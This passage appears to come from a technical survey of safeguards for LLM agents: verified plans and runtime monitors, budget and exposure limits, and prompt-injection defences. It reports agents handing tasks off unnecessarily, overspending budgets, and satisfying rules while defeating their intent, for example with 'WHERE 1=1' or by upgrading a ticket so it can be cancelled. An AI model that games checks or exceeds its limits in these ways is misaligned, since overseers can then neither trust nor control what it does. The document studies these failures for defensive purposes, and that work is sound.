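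Soteria finds the omission without running the plan. For every stage s, it builds a formula Σ(s) that describes all the situations in which the agent could be at that point. A tool call adds the tool's postcondition to the formula, and a guard adds its condition. Where two branches meet, Soteria joins their formulas with "or". It then passes the plan to Dafny, a program that tries to prove statements about other programs automatically. Dafny has to prove three properties:

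| Property | What Dafny has to prove |
|---|---|
| Every tool call respects its contract | If Σ(s) and the guard hold, the tool's precondition holds |
| The plan can't get stuck | Every stage is reachable, and at every branch at least one guard is true |
| The plan follows the policy | Every rule holds at the end of every path |

To prove the third property, Soteria adds a proof-only log to the plan. The log records the order, inputs and result of each relevant call, and which tools' outputs each value came from. For the airline rule, every cancellation in the log must have an earlier flown-flight check for the same reservation with the result "true". The faulty plan cancels without such a check, so Dafny reports an error. The LLM receives a description of the problem and can revise the plan, with up to eight retries in the main experiments. If no version passes completely, Soteria uses the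 one for which Dafny proved the most.

When Dafny verifies a plan that contains a sub-plan, it uses only the sub-plan's contract. In tests by He and colleagues on the airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed verification within the retry limit when the LLM had a library of sub-plans. Without the library, the LLM had to write longer plans, and 38 of 60 passed.

A verified plan doesn't guarantee a compliant run, because another LLM carries it out and may call a different tool, so Soteria also has a runtime monitor. Before each call, the monitor adds the proposed call to the record of the run and checks the record against the rules. If the call would break a rule, the monitor blocks it and returns the reason, and the agent can use the plan to find a permitted next step. After the call, the monitor compares the result with the tool's postcondition and stops the run if they disagree, because the proof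 depends on the tool behaving as described. At the end of the run, it checks for required actions that weren't taken, such as reading a file again after writing it. Soteria also has a strict mode that allows only calls in the plan, which should make it harder for instructions hidden in a tool's output to redirect the agent.

### What Soteria's results show

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four LLMs on 207 tasks: 50 involving airline reservations, 114 involving retail orders, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with files, documents and terminals. They compared it with an unguarded agent and three existing guardrails. Soteria had no rule violations with any model, and on average its success rate was 1.7 times that of the best alternative.

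The researchers counted violations using the same rules that the monitor enforces, so a working monitor should score 100% almost by definition. The score shows that the monitor works as designed, but it can't reveal missing or incorrect rules. The researchers also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results, so they hadn't fixed the standard in advance. The success rate depends on the same rules because it counts only tasks completed without a violation.

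The benchmarks' own scoring of whether the agent completed the task, regardless of violations, avoids this problem:

| Model | Airline, unguarded → Soteria | Retail, unguarded → Soteria | Toolathlon, unguarded → Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0% → 60.0% | 27.2% → 35.1% | 11.6% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0% → 62.0% | 37.7% → 45.6% | 14.0% → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0% → 70.0% | 38.6% → 56.1% | 16.3% → 9.3% |
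| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0% → 88.0% | 53.5% → 90.4% | 30.2% → 18.6% |

Every model completed more of the airline and retail tasks with Soteria. The largest gain, for Opus on retail, came mostly from guidance. Unguarded, Opus often collected all the information it needed and then handed the customer to a human. It called the expected tool in only 57% of the tasks that required a change to an order, but in all of them when it had a plan that named the change.

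On Toolathlon, the two Claude models completed fewer tasks with Soteria, and Opus fell from 13 tasks to eight. Without Soteria, however, Opus broke at least one rule in eight of its 13 completed tasks. The researchers count only tasks completed without breaking a rule, and by that measure Soteria raised Opus's success from five tasks to eight. Which comparison matters more depends on how serious the broken rules were, since failing to reread a file after writing it is less serious than deleting the wrong file.

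He and colleagues also added Soteria's components one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: success (violations) | Gemini 3 Flash: success (violations) |
|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 44% (13) | 32% (27) |
| With verification | 46% (10) | 32% (24) |
| With verification and sub-plans | 50% (12) | 38% (22) |
| With the monitor as well | 60% (0) | 62% (0) |

Verifying the plans alone barely raised the success rate, since the agents could still depart from them. Adding the monitor raised it most, but part of this gain again follows from the definition of success. Gemini completed 62% of the tasks with and without the monitor, but its success rate rose from 38% to 62% because none of the completed tasks contained a violation any more.

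For the weakest model, even the advantage over simpler guardrails is uncertain. In the main test, AgentSpec, a rule-based monitor without a verified plan, also completed 60% of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini. In five repeats of this test with only three planning retries, Soteria's average success rate was 50.8% and AgentSpec's was 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. AgentSpec averaged 4.4 violations per run and Soteria had none. Together, the results are good evidence that a monitor can enforce formal rules without making customer-service agents less useful, and that a plan can help a capable model finish its work. They are much weaker evidence that proving the plan correct in advance adds a lot once a monitor is in place.

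### When the formal version is wrong

A proof about formulas doesn't show that the formulas match the policy. Likewise, VAL, the program that planning competitions use to test plans, can verify that a plan solves a formal problem, but not that the problem is the one the user described.

Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) measured in *Planetarium* how often an LLM gets the problem wrong when it translates a description into PDDL, the language used in planning competitions. Because the same problem can be written correctly in many ways, their program turns the translation and a reference answer into graphs of objects and facts, adds the facts that must be true whenever the goal is reached, and tests whether the two graphs match apart from the objects' names. Of the translations by GPT-4o, 96.1% had valid syntax and 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve, but only 24.8%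 described the right problem. For most of the others, a planner would have produced a valid plan for the wrong problem. Dantas and colleagues give a range of 24.8% to 34.2% for this benchmark and call specification the bottleneck of the whole field.

Those figures are for older models, and a narrower task gives much better results. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models from 2025 on translating only the goal, given a formal description of the domain and a list of the available objects. Employees of the researchers' company wrote 90 goals in everyday language, 45 of which were impossible to express in the given domain. The models answered between 92% and 96% correctly. Their most common mistake was to produce a formal goal for an impossible one, which each model did in two to four of the 45 cases. A user who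 sees only the finished plan would not notice such an error.

Translating whole problems is still difficult. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that accepts a translation only if its syntax is valid, a planner can solve it, VAL confirms the plan, and a second LLM call finds that the translation matches the description. If a check fails, the model receives feedback and gets up to two more attempts. With GPT-4.1-mini and one worked example, the pipeline accepted 58% of the Planetarium problems, but only 42% matched the reference. For problems with numbers or durations, it accepted 73%, but only 7% matched. The comparison with the reference was stricter for these problems, and some mismatches may have been harmless differences in wording. Even so, the gap is a reason for caution about checking budgets this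 way, because a budget is a numerical condition. Rosa and colleagues report the same general pattern with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

The researchers then judged 24 of the outputs by hand. The LLM critic had accepted 12 of them, but three of those didn't match the description. Of the 12 it had rejected, eight did match. The sample is small, and the researchers chose it to cover different kinds of cases, so it can't give reliable error rates. But the critic agreed with human judgement in only 13 of the 24 cases, so it can't serve as the final check.

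A formal step can make a judgement less accurate. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 translate plans into a formal model, then used a conventional program to check whether each plan reached its goal. Excluding the 6.9% of plans whose translation couldn't be processed, the result was correct for 95.9%. When GPT-5 judged the same plans directly, it was correct for 99.6%. Some of its formal models passed the check without fully reflecting what the plan was meant to do. However, unlike a direct judgement, a formal model can be inspected and reused. Organisations can therefore get more from formal rules that people review once and apply to thousands of tasks than from new ones that an LLM writes for each task. He and colleagues took this approach, going through each policy clause by clause, which took a few hours per benchmark.

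### When the condition holds but the intent is missed

Even a reviewed rule may be easier to satisfy than its author meant. Soteria's printed rules contain several examples. One sets compensation at $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one, but its formula only requires the amount to match one of these rates, regardless of what happened to the flight. Another rule requires the flight to have been cancelled or delayed. An agent could therefore pay three passengers a total of $300 for a delay that entitles them to $150, and both formulas would hold.

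A database rule requires any command that deletes rows to contain the word WHERE, which normally restricts the deletion to certain rows. But "WHERE 1=1" is true for every row, so a command that includes it would satisfy the rule and still empty the table. Similarly, the requirement to read a file after writing it ensures that the agent opens the file, but not that it notices an error in it.

An agent may reach such a gap just by trying to help. In one airline task, a customer wanted to cancel a reservation, which the airline allows for business-class tickets, among other cases. An unguarded GPT-5.4-mini agent upgraded the ticket to business class and then cancelled it, and the benchmark gave it full credit. He and colleagues count this as a policy breach, and their monitor would have stopped the agent because the agent hadn't checked whether any of the flights had already been flown. But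 the printed rule only requires an earlier lookup that shows a business-class cabin. If the agent had upgraded the ticket, looked up the reservation again, passed the check for flown flights and then cancelled, it would apparently have satisfied every rule about cancellation.

A designer can close each of these gaps after finding it. The compensation formula needs one more condition, and the cancellation rule could refer to the cabin the customer originally bought. It also helps to check something closer to the outcome that matters. For example, counting the rows a deletion would affect is a better test than looking for a word in the command. But a formal proof doesn't show which gaps remain, because it uses the formula as its definition of success.

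### What retries do to an imperfect check

Retrying makes undetected gaps more dangerous. Suppose that a checker accepts every correct result and also 5% of wrong ones, and that the agent retries until the checker accepts something. If a share q of the agent's attempts are correct and the attempts are independent, the share of accepted results that are wrong is

0.05(1 − q) / (q + 0.05(1 − q)).

If half of the attempts are correct, the share of accepted results that are wrong is 0.025 / 0.525, or 4.8%. If only a tenth are correct, it is 0.045 / 0.145, or 31%. The checker is equally good in both cases, but the agent that is usually wrong gives it more wrong results to accept.

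If the agent had only one attempt, 31% of accepted results would still be wrong, but far fewer results would be accepted. The agent delivers a wrong result in 4.5% of tasks with one attempt, 11.6% with three attempts and 31% with unlimited attempts. With one attempt, it delivers no result in 85.5% of tasks. Retries turn some of these harmless failures into completed tasks, some of which have wrong results.

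An independent second check that also accepts 5% of wrong results would reduce the 31% to about 2%, but the two checks would have to fail for different reasons. Two calls to the same LLM, or two programs that enforce the same faulty formula, will often accept the same mistake.

Real attempts are rarely independent either. A strict program will reject the same wrong result every time, which makes retrying without feedback less dangerous than the formula suggests. But an agent that learns why the checker rejected its work can change whatever caused the rejection without fixing the underlying error. The pipeline of Rosa and colleagues offers slight evidence of this. In one group of problems, feedback raised the share that the pipeline accepted from 40% to 42%, while the share that matched the reference fell from 67% to 57%.

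The number of rejections helps indicate how likely an accepted result is to be wrong. Suppose that half of an agent's tasks are easy, with q = 0.5, and half are hard, with q = 0.1. If the checker accepts the first attempt, the result is wrong about 10% of the time. If it accepts the fourth after three rejections, the task is probably a hard one, and the result is wrong about 21% of the time. A designer can therefore limit the agent to a few attempts and then have it hand the task to a person, along with the number of attempts and the reasons for each rejection.

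## What can a budget limit, and how is it enforced?

A limit on attempts is one of the simplest budgets, because a program can count attempts without judging them. A program can enforce other budgets the same way if it can measure what the agent uses and stop it in time, which is much easier for some resources than for others.

### What a program can count

| Resource | When the program learns the amount | What it can enforce |
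|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Before each call | An exact cap, by refusing the next call |
| Money | Before each payment, if the price is fixed | An exact cap, if every payment passes through the program |
| Time | Continuously | An exact cap only if it can interrupt an action in progress |
| Tokens | After the model finishes its reply | A cap that one reply can overshoot |

Tokens are the pieces of words that an LLM reads and writes, and providers usually charge by the token. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, explain that a program receives a model call's token count only when the call returns. The program can then refuse the next call, but it can't stop a single call from using too many tokens. In one of their trials, an agent with a cap of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the program halted it.

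A program can avoid such overshoots by starting a call only if the remaining budget covers the most tokens that call could use. If the next prompt has 10,000 tokens and the designer limits replies to 4,000, the program should refuse the call unless at least 14,000 tokens remain. The agent may then finish with part of its budget unused.

The designer also has to decide what counts against the budget. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) counts a tool call only if it succeeds. This is reasonable for searches, but a payment request that times out may still have gone through. A safety budget should count such a payment as spent until there is proof that it failed.

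### A cap on the average and a cap on every run

The constrained Markov decision process is a standard model for planning with limited resources. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent in state s chooses an action a and gets a reward r(s, a), and the probabilities of the next state depend only on s and a. The constrained version also gives each action a cost c(s, a). The planner looks for a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, that

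maximises E[Σ r(s, a)] subject to E[Σ c(s, a)] ≤ B.

The sums cover all the steps of a run, and E is the average over many runs. Because the constraint applies to the average, single runs can go far over B. Suppose a thorough search for a trip takes 20 tool calls and a quick one takes four. With an average cap of 12, the agent may choose at random and search thoroughly half the time.

A hard budget requires Σ c(s, a) ≤ B in every run, not just on average. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines its problem this way. Its agents should answer as many questions correctly as possible on average, but may not exceed a fixed number of calls to each tool on any question.

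A hard budget looks harder to plan with, but a simple change turns it into an ordinary planning problem. The designer adds the remaining budget b to the state, subtracts the cost of each action from it, and removes any action that costs more than b. The best value that the agent can expect from a state is then

V(s, b) = max over actions a with c(s, a) ≤ b of { r(s, a) + E[V(s′, b − c(s, a))] }

where s′ is the next state. No run can exceed the budget, because no available action can make b negative. If the cost of an action is uncertain, the designer has to use the most it could cost.

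Suppose the booking agent has booked its flight and still needs one call each for the hotel and the registration. With three calls left, it can search again and still finish. With two left, a search would make the trip impossible to complete, so V is higher if it books now. The bookings are the same in both cases, so a planner without access to b can't tell them apart. Including b makes the problem larger, though. Tracking $1,000 in steps of $10 and up to 12 tool calls turns each state of the bookings into 101 × 13 = 1,313 states.

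Li and colleagues apply the idea to LLM agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Their agent explores several lines of research as branches of a tree, and an LLM scores each branch by its progress. A program then picks the next branch at random, giving each one a weight of

score^(1/r)

where r is the fraction of the budget that remains, measured by whichever of calls and tokens is closer to running out. If two branches have scores of 0.8 and 0.4, the program picks the better one 67% of the time with a full budget and 94% of the time with a quarter left. If the tool budget runs out before the agent has an answer, the program makes it answer from the most promising branch.

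With a 20-billion-parameter open model and five tool calls per question, this method answered an average of 33.8% of questions correctly across four benchmarks. A baseline that made independent attempts and took the most common answer needed 20 calls to reach 33.4%. In a test with ten calls, the score fell from 38.8% to 30.9% when the choice of branch no longer depended on the remaining budget. The paper also proves that a large enough budget will very probably produce an answer if some branch makes steady progress, but the proof doesn't cover whether that answer is correct.

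### What models do when told their budget

An LLM agent could in principle track its own resource use, so some researchers have tested how models behave when a prompt includes the budget. Liu and colleagues gave agents difficult research questions, a search engine and a page reader, and capped the calls to each tool. Their Budget Tracker adds a note after every tool response with the number of calls used and remaining. It also gives the agent initial advice on how to use its calls.

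With a cap of 100 calls per tool, the tracker raised accuracy on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web-search questions, by one to two percentage points for each of three models from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results show how the cap and the tracker affected spending:

| Budget Tracker | Cap per tool | Accuracy | Average searches | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2¢ |
| No | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 8.0¢ |
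| No | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9¢ |
| Yes | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8¢ |

Without the tracker, the agent hardly used the extra searches when the cap rose from 30 to 100, because it stopped once it concluded that it had found the answer or was stuck. With the tracker, it was as accurate at a cap of ten as it had been without one at a cap of 100. But it spent more than the agent without a tracker did under the same cap. The researchers intended this, since the tracker's note includes an instruction to make the best use of resources. However, an agent that is shown a large remaining budget may try to use it, so a designer should set a safety cap at an amount that the agent can safely spend in full.

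Liu and colleagues also built a larger system called BATS. It adjusts its plan to the remaining budget, checks each proposed answer against the clues in the question, and decides whether to continue or try another approach. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and caps of 100, BATS answered 24.6% of BrowseComp questions correctly, compared with 12.6% for the basic agent. A version that stopped at its first verified answer reached 18.7%, so about half of the gain came from spending the rest of the budget on further attempts.

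In these experiments, the surrounding program ended every run when a cap was reached, so they can't show whether models obey a budget. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) let the models overspend. In its main test, a model had to describe 500 people, places and other things taken from real chat logs, and could search the web first. The prompt gave a total budget of $10,000 and a price per search. At $25 per search, the budget covered searches for 400 of the 500 descriptions, and at $50 it covered 200.

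Most models searched less as the price rose, but they still systematically exceeded the budget. Qwen3-30B-A3B stayed closest to it, followed by GPT-OSS-120B. Gemma and another version of Qwen often overspent even when a search cost more than $50, and the Llama and Mistral models responded only weakly to the price. When the prompt left the budget implicit, all the models failed to control their spending. The six models named in the discussion of these overruns are open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence of how well the strongest current models would comply.

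Models also used searches where they didn't help. GPT-5.5 had an average factuality score of 0.85 without any searches. It scored the same when it could decide whether to search, which it did for 32% of the descriptions. With hindsight, searching only where it improved the result would have meant searching for 39% of them and would have raised the score to 0.94. The model searched fairly close to the ideal number of times, but often for the wrong descriptions.

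For the open models, Wu and colleagues trained small classifiers on internal activations to predict when a model would need help. A program then gave the available searches to the descriptions with the highest predicted need. When the budget covered searches for 40% of the descriptions, Gemma scored 0.71 with this method, up from 0.67 when the program allowed a search whenever the model started one, until the budget ran out.

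### Where to keep the account

A prompt can help an agent plan its spending, but it can't enforce a hard budget. Ye and Tan call the prompt soft enforcement, and for hard enforcement they use a separate program that tracks consumption and halts the agent, whether or not the agent cooperates. Every action that uses the budget must go through this program, and the agent must not be able to change the program's record. If the booking agent can also run its own code and has the traveller's card details, it could pay an airline directly, and the program would not record the payment.

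Estimating costs in advance doesn't replace this account. In *BAMAS*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) use integer linear programming to choose a team of LLMs whose estimated cost fits a budget. They assume 500 input tokens per call and take the output length from the longest reply in 50 sample tasks. A real run can exceed both figures. Their training method penalises overruns, which discourages them but doesn't stop a run once its budget is spent.

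### Dividing a budget among agents

Ye and Tan describe a research system from late 2025 in which two of four agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days. The system had no budget or cost monitoring, and the team discovered the problem from a $47,000 bill. If agents can create other agents, one could escape a limit that applies only to itself, and even a cap on every agent would leave the total unlimited if they could keep creating new ones.

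Their solution adds resources and time limits to an agent's contract. An agent with budget B may delegate work only if the budgets b₁, …, bₖ that it gives to its k workers satisfy

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₖ ≤ B.

If every worker stays within its own budget, their total consumption can't exceed B. The same rule applies when a worker delegates part of its task, so further delegation can't push the total above B.

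Ye and Tan recommend holding back 10% to 15% of B for coordination and surprises. For example, an agent with 100,000 tokens could keep 10,000 in a shared pool and give three workers 30,000 each. If the first worker finishes after using 20,000, its other 10,000 return to the pool, which then holds 20,000 for workers that need more.

The rule guarantees that the total stays within budget only if workers can't exceed their limits, and a token cap doesn't stop them from doing so. The agent that used 56,000 tokens exceeded its cap by 16,000, more than the recommended reserve from a budget of 100,000. A designer would need either a larger reserve or the stricter rule about starting calls.

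The paper's four experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite:

| Experiment | What differed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 70 programming problems, one agent writing code and another testing it | At most 3 rounds and 50,000 tokens, or up to 6 rounds with no token cap | 90% fewer tokens with the contract, and 52.9% solved instead of 60.0% |
| 50 research topics, three agents working in sequence | Contracts or no limits | No set of worker budgets exceeded the parent's |
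| 50 logic puzzles | Three levels of reasoning effort and time | 70% solved at the fastest setting and 86% at the slowest |
| 24 crisis messages | A quality threshold and a limit on rounds, or neither | 23% fewer tokens with the contract, with no significant difference in quality |

The cap probably explains little of the token saving in the programming result. The contracted agents used an average of only 3,461 tokens, far below the 50,000-token cap, and they also had half as many rounds and saw their remaining budget in the prompt. Without a contract, token use varied enormously between problems. A few very long runs must have raised the average, and a cap is meant to stop such runs. The difference in problems solved was not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

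The research experiment counted a violation only if the workers' allocated budgets added up to more than the parent's. The software refuses such allocations, so zero violations shows that it works as designed. In the same experiment, a worker overshot its cap. The puzzle experiment measured the trade-off between effort and accuracy, not the delegation of budgets. The experiments give good evidence that an outside program can stop runaway agents, but weaker evidence that it can do so without reducing the quality of the work. They didn't test several levels of delegation.

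### Why exposure needs a price

A limit on the number of calls or payments doesn't distinguish between very different losses. A spending limit has a similar problem. For example, flight B would fit the limit more easily because it is cheaper, even though it is non-refundable and the agent would lose only $60 by cancelling flight A. To budget exposure, the designer needs to estimate the loss that would remain from each action after every attempt to reverse it.

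*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) describes a way to do this for a fleet of agents with the same owner. For each action, an outside program deducts an amount, c_γ, from the budget. This amount is the γ-quantile of the loss that remains after cancellations, refunds and repairs. With γ = 0.95, the remaining loss has a 95% chance of being at most c_γ.

In the paper's simulation, the company recovers a random share of each purchase's price, averaging 75%. The average loss on a $15,000 purchase is therefore $3,750. In the worst 5% of cases, the loss exceeds 52% of the price, so the charge against the budget is $7,800. A $250,000 budget allows 32 such purchases.

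A quantile can hide rare but large losses. Suppose the airline usually refunds all but $60 of flight A's price but sometimes fails to pay any refund. If this happens 4% of the time, the 95% charge is $60. If it happens 6% of the time, the charge is $520. Adding charges can also understate the combined loss. Ten bookings, each with an independent 4% risk of a failed refund, would have total charges of $600, but the 95% quantile of their combined loss is $1,520 because it includes two failures. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge this weakness and mention expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, as an alternative that works better when losses are added.

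### Reserving the loss before acting

The program keeps an account for each agent, its workflow and the company. Before an action, it adds the action's charge to the amounts already reserved or committed in each account. If any total would exceed its budget, the program refuses the action or refers it to a person. Otherwise it reserves the charge in all the accounts at once. It confirms the reservation when the action goes through and cancels it if the action doesn't.

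The reservation has to come before the action because agents may act at the same time. If $10,000 remains and two agents each check the balance before making an $8,000 purchase, both could find enough money and together overspend. With reservations, the first request leaves $2,000 and the program refuses the second.

The program, not the agent, decides how much each action deducts from the budget. It identifies the type of action from the tool and the request, and later checks that type against the receipt. If it can't identify the type, it deducts the largest amount for any type that matches. Splitting a large purchase into small ones doesn't save budget, because the deductions add up to about the same amount. If a person approves an action beyond the limit, the program records it in a separate allowance and leaves the normal budget unchanged.

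### Fifty purchasing agents

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested the shared budget in a simulation of 50 purchasing agents. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000, with a limit on how often it ordered, and the company tolerated total exposure of $250,000. The agents normally bought independently. During a price alert that lasted 50 of the simulation's 1,000 time steps, each became 100 times as likely to propose a purchase. At these rates, the fleet would propose about 24 purchases outside the alert and 125 during it.

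When only individual agents had limits, every purchase was allowed, but the fleet exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With the shared budget, the fleet never exceeded its tolerance, and its average exposure was 48% of it, because the program charged 52% of each price and the average loss was only 25%.

With 1,000 agents and the same tolerance of $250,000, individual limits let exposure reach 48 times the tolerance. This follows almost directly from the setup, since 20 times as many agents made about 20 times as many purchases. The shared budget kept exposure at about the same level for every fleet size. A circuit breaker, which halts all purchases once the observed loss reaches the tolerance, did less well, ending slightly above the tolerance when losses were reported immediately and at 2.2 times the tolerance when they were reported 50 steps late.

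Stock markets provide a precedent. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers with direct access to a market to have automatic controls that reject orders exceeding preset limits on total credit or capital. On 1 August 2012, a faulty system at the broker Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost over $460 million. The SEC found in 2013 that the account holding the unwanted positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the account to any automatic control on the firm's overall exposure. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler point out that such checks cap one known quantity, whereas agents can cause many kinds of loss that are harder to compare.

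### When the price is wrong

The shared budget limits the charges, so it limits the real loss only if the charges are right. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler varied them to see what happens when they aren't:

| Error | Result |
|---|---|
| Charges half as high as they should be | The fleet exceeded its tolerance in 32% of runs |
| Charges four times too high | The fleet completed only 5% of the proposed purchases by value |
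| Cooperating agents label final payments as refundable | They exceeded the tolerance in 77% of runs |
| The price alert also cuts average recovery from 75% to 25% | The fleet exceeded its tolerance in 59% of runs |

It is safer to set a charge too high than too low, because people will notice when a high charge blocks useful work, while a low one lets losses grow as the account still shows money available. The refundable-payment test shows why the program has to identify each action itself.

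Correlated losses are harder to handle. When the alert reduces recovery, the average loss becomes 75% of the price, while the program still charges 52%. The program can raise the charge after detecting the change, but it must do so almost immediately. With a five-step delay, the fleet still exceeded its tolerance in 39% of runs, and a ten-step delay was no better than having no detector. The agents propose about 25 purchases in ten steps, so most of the budget may be gone by then.

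Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks to find out whether agents act together. When an attacker planted the same instruction where agents with different tasks would read it, an average of 84% of them took the same external action. This is good evidence that a common cause can make many agents act alike, but it doesn't show that their losses are correlated or that recovery becomes harder at the same time.

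All the results about losses come from a simulation with constructed prices. The program was given the true distribution of losses unless the researchers deliberately changed it, and no real company can expect to have that information. The simulation also left out refunds and didn't test the full cycle of reserving, confirming and cancelling. It shows why separate limits can fail together, but not how accurately anyone could price a deleted database or a leaked document.

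### How large the limit should be

A limit that is safe during a price alert also blocks purchases that might have been worth making. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation, a budget equal to the company's tolerance allowed all the ordinary purchases before the alert but only 14% of those during it. Afterwards, ordinary purchases had to wait until the budget was renewed. Doubling the budget allowed more purchases, but the fleet exceeded the company's tolerance in up to 33% of runs. Setting charges at half their correct level produced nearly the same rate, because either change lets the fleet buy twice as much.

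The shared account also lets one group of agents block another. When a faulty workflow used up the budget, an unrelated one could complete only 48% of its normal work. Limiting each workflow to 60% of the budget raised this to 89%. In another test, a person could approve up to 50 further purchases per period. This restored 93% of the work after the alert and added $75,000 of exposure, all of it recorded as approved.

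For a single task, the user's request or past runs can help set the limit. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) uses both to protect agents from instructions that attackers hide in web pages, files or tool outputs. An LLM extracts explicit limits from the request, such as a maximum of three emails, and a program blocks any action that would exceed them. The program also counts tool calls, actions that change something and tokens, and compares each count with those from similar past tasks. It sets each threshold at the 95th percentile of normal runs.

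On DTap, the hardest of four security benchmarks, RATION reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 38.7% to 16.5%, and agents completed slightly more of their tasks during attacks. On the other three, at most 1.4% of attacks succeeded with RATION. Du and colleagues also added the controls one at a time on AgentDyn, one of those three. With only limits on individual actions, 22.4% of attacks succeeded. Adding explicit limits on totals reduced this to 9.1%, a list of permitted tools to 5.9%, and the thresholds from past runs to 1.4%. The last step also reduced task completion during attacks from 63.6% to 57.3%.

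When an agent reaches a threshold set from past runs, the program asks it to reconsider and then raises the threshold by half. After five warnings, the threshold is 7.6 times its original value. Warning the agent instead of stopping it lets an unusual but legitimate task continue, and may give a misled agent a chance to return to its work. But an agent that persists can pass every threshold, so any total it must never exceed needs an explicit limit.

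## How do the three mechanisms work together, and where do they conflict?

A hard limit can cause a loss as well as prevent one. If the booking agent uses its twelfth and last tool call while it holds a hotel room it no longer needs, it can't cancel the room, and the traveller pays $330 for nothing. The budget must therefore reserve enough for the fallback, the stored course of action that brings the agent to a safe stop from its current state. The size of this reserve depends on what the agent has actually booked and what it plans to do next, so setting it requires information from both the checks and the planner.

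### One loop

The three mechanisms fit into a single loop:

1. The planner proposes a plan that completes the task within every limit.
2. A checker tests whether the precondition of the next subgoal's contract holds in the state that the agent has observed.
3. A budget program tests whether the agent can afford the plan's next action and, wherever that action leads, the fallback.
4. The agent executes that one action.
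5. The budget program debits what the action cost.
6. The checker compares the result with what the contract guarantees, using evidence that the planner didn't write.
7. If the result is right and the rest of the plan still fits, the agent continues with the next action. Otherwise the planner makes a new plan. If no plan passes the tests, or the planner has used up its attempts, the agent carries out the fallback.

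The planner controls only the first step. The debit comes before the result is checked because the money is spent whether or not the result is right. An agent that keeps failing the same check therefore uses up its budget and has to stop.

Some robotics systems have a similar structure. Reeves (2024), in *Magellan*, describes a program that carries out long missions for several mobile robots. It plans precise movements over a short horizon, guided by a rougher estimate of the whole mission. It uses the same estimate to detect early that the mission plan has become impossible, and reports the cause to a higher-level planner, which replans. The thesis also describes a planner that quickly generates a route from a simplified model of the robot. A separate validator estimates the route's risk from a more accurate model and, if the risk is too high, gives the planner extra constraints for the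 next attempt.

### The admission rule

Step 3 needs an exact test. Let b be the remaining budget, c̄(s, a) the most that action a could cost in state s, and F(s) the most that the fallback could cost from s. The budget program admits the action only if

c̄(s, a) + F(s′) ≤ b for every state s′ that the action could lead to.

If the agent has several budgets, the action must pass this test for each of them.

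The rule guarantees that the agent always has enough budget left to stop. At the start the booking agent has nothing to cancel, so F(s) is zero and b covers it. Suppose b covers F(s) at some later step. If the agent takes an admitted action, at least b − c̄(s, a) remains afterwards, and the rule admits an action only if this amount covers F(s′) in any state the action could lead to. If the program admits no action, the agent immediately carries out the fallback, which b covers. By induction, b covers F(s) at every step of the run. The argument resembles the proof of recursive feasibility, with the fallback in place of the leftover plan.

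The exposure cap applies this rule to money that the agent can't get back. The agent loses nothing immediately when it buys flight A, but the fallback would then cost $60. The registration costs it $100 immediately and adds nothing to the cost of the fallback.

The guarantee depends on a complete list of the states an action could lead to. If a payment request times out, for example, the airline may still have issued the ticket, so the program must also reserve enough to cancel it. Waiting also counts as an action. If the hotel gives full refunds only until midnight, waiting until one minute past may raise the agent's exposure from $0 to $330. The program should test a wait as it would test a purchase and, if the wait fails the test, have the agent cancel or finish before the deadline. If the designer replaces the worst case with a high quantile of the loss, as the irreversibility budget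 does, the guarantee becomes probabilistic.

The rule protects the agent's ability to stop but doesn't ensure that it can finish. It would let the agent book the fixed-rate hotel first, so the agent still depends on step 1, which requires every plan to end with a complete booking.

### The booking example, solved

The booking agent still has to choose the order in which to buy flight A, the flexible hotel and the registration, which together cost $950. The order matters because prices can change between purchases.

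Suppose the agent buys flight A first and the flexible hotel rate then rises from $330 to $420. The trip would cost $1,040. The fixed-rate hotel would reduce the total to $870 but raise the exposure to $410. Exchanging flight A for flight B would cost $60 and add $380 of exposure. No complete booking fits the limits, so the agent cancels the flight and loses $60.

If the agent books the flexible hotel first and flight A then rises from $520 to $580, the trip would cost $1,010, and flight B still breaks the exposure cap. Again no complete booking fits, but this time the agent cancels the hotel and loses no money. While prices are uncertain, the agent should therefore start with the purchase that is cheapest to undo and leave the non-refundable registration until last.

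If prices don't change, ten calls complete the trip:

| Call | Action | Calls left | Calls needed to cancel | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Look up flights, hotels and registration | 9 | 0 | $0 |
| 4 | Book the flexible hotel | 8 | 1 | $0 |
| 5 | Read the hotel's confirmation | 7 | 1 | $0 |
| 6 | Check the price of flight A again | 6 | 1 | $0 |
| 7 | Book flight A | 5 | 2 | $60 |
| 8 | Read the airline's confirmation | 4 | 2 | $60 |
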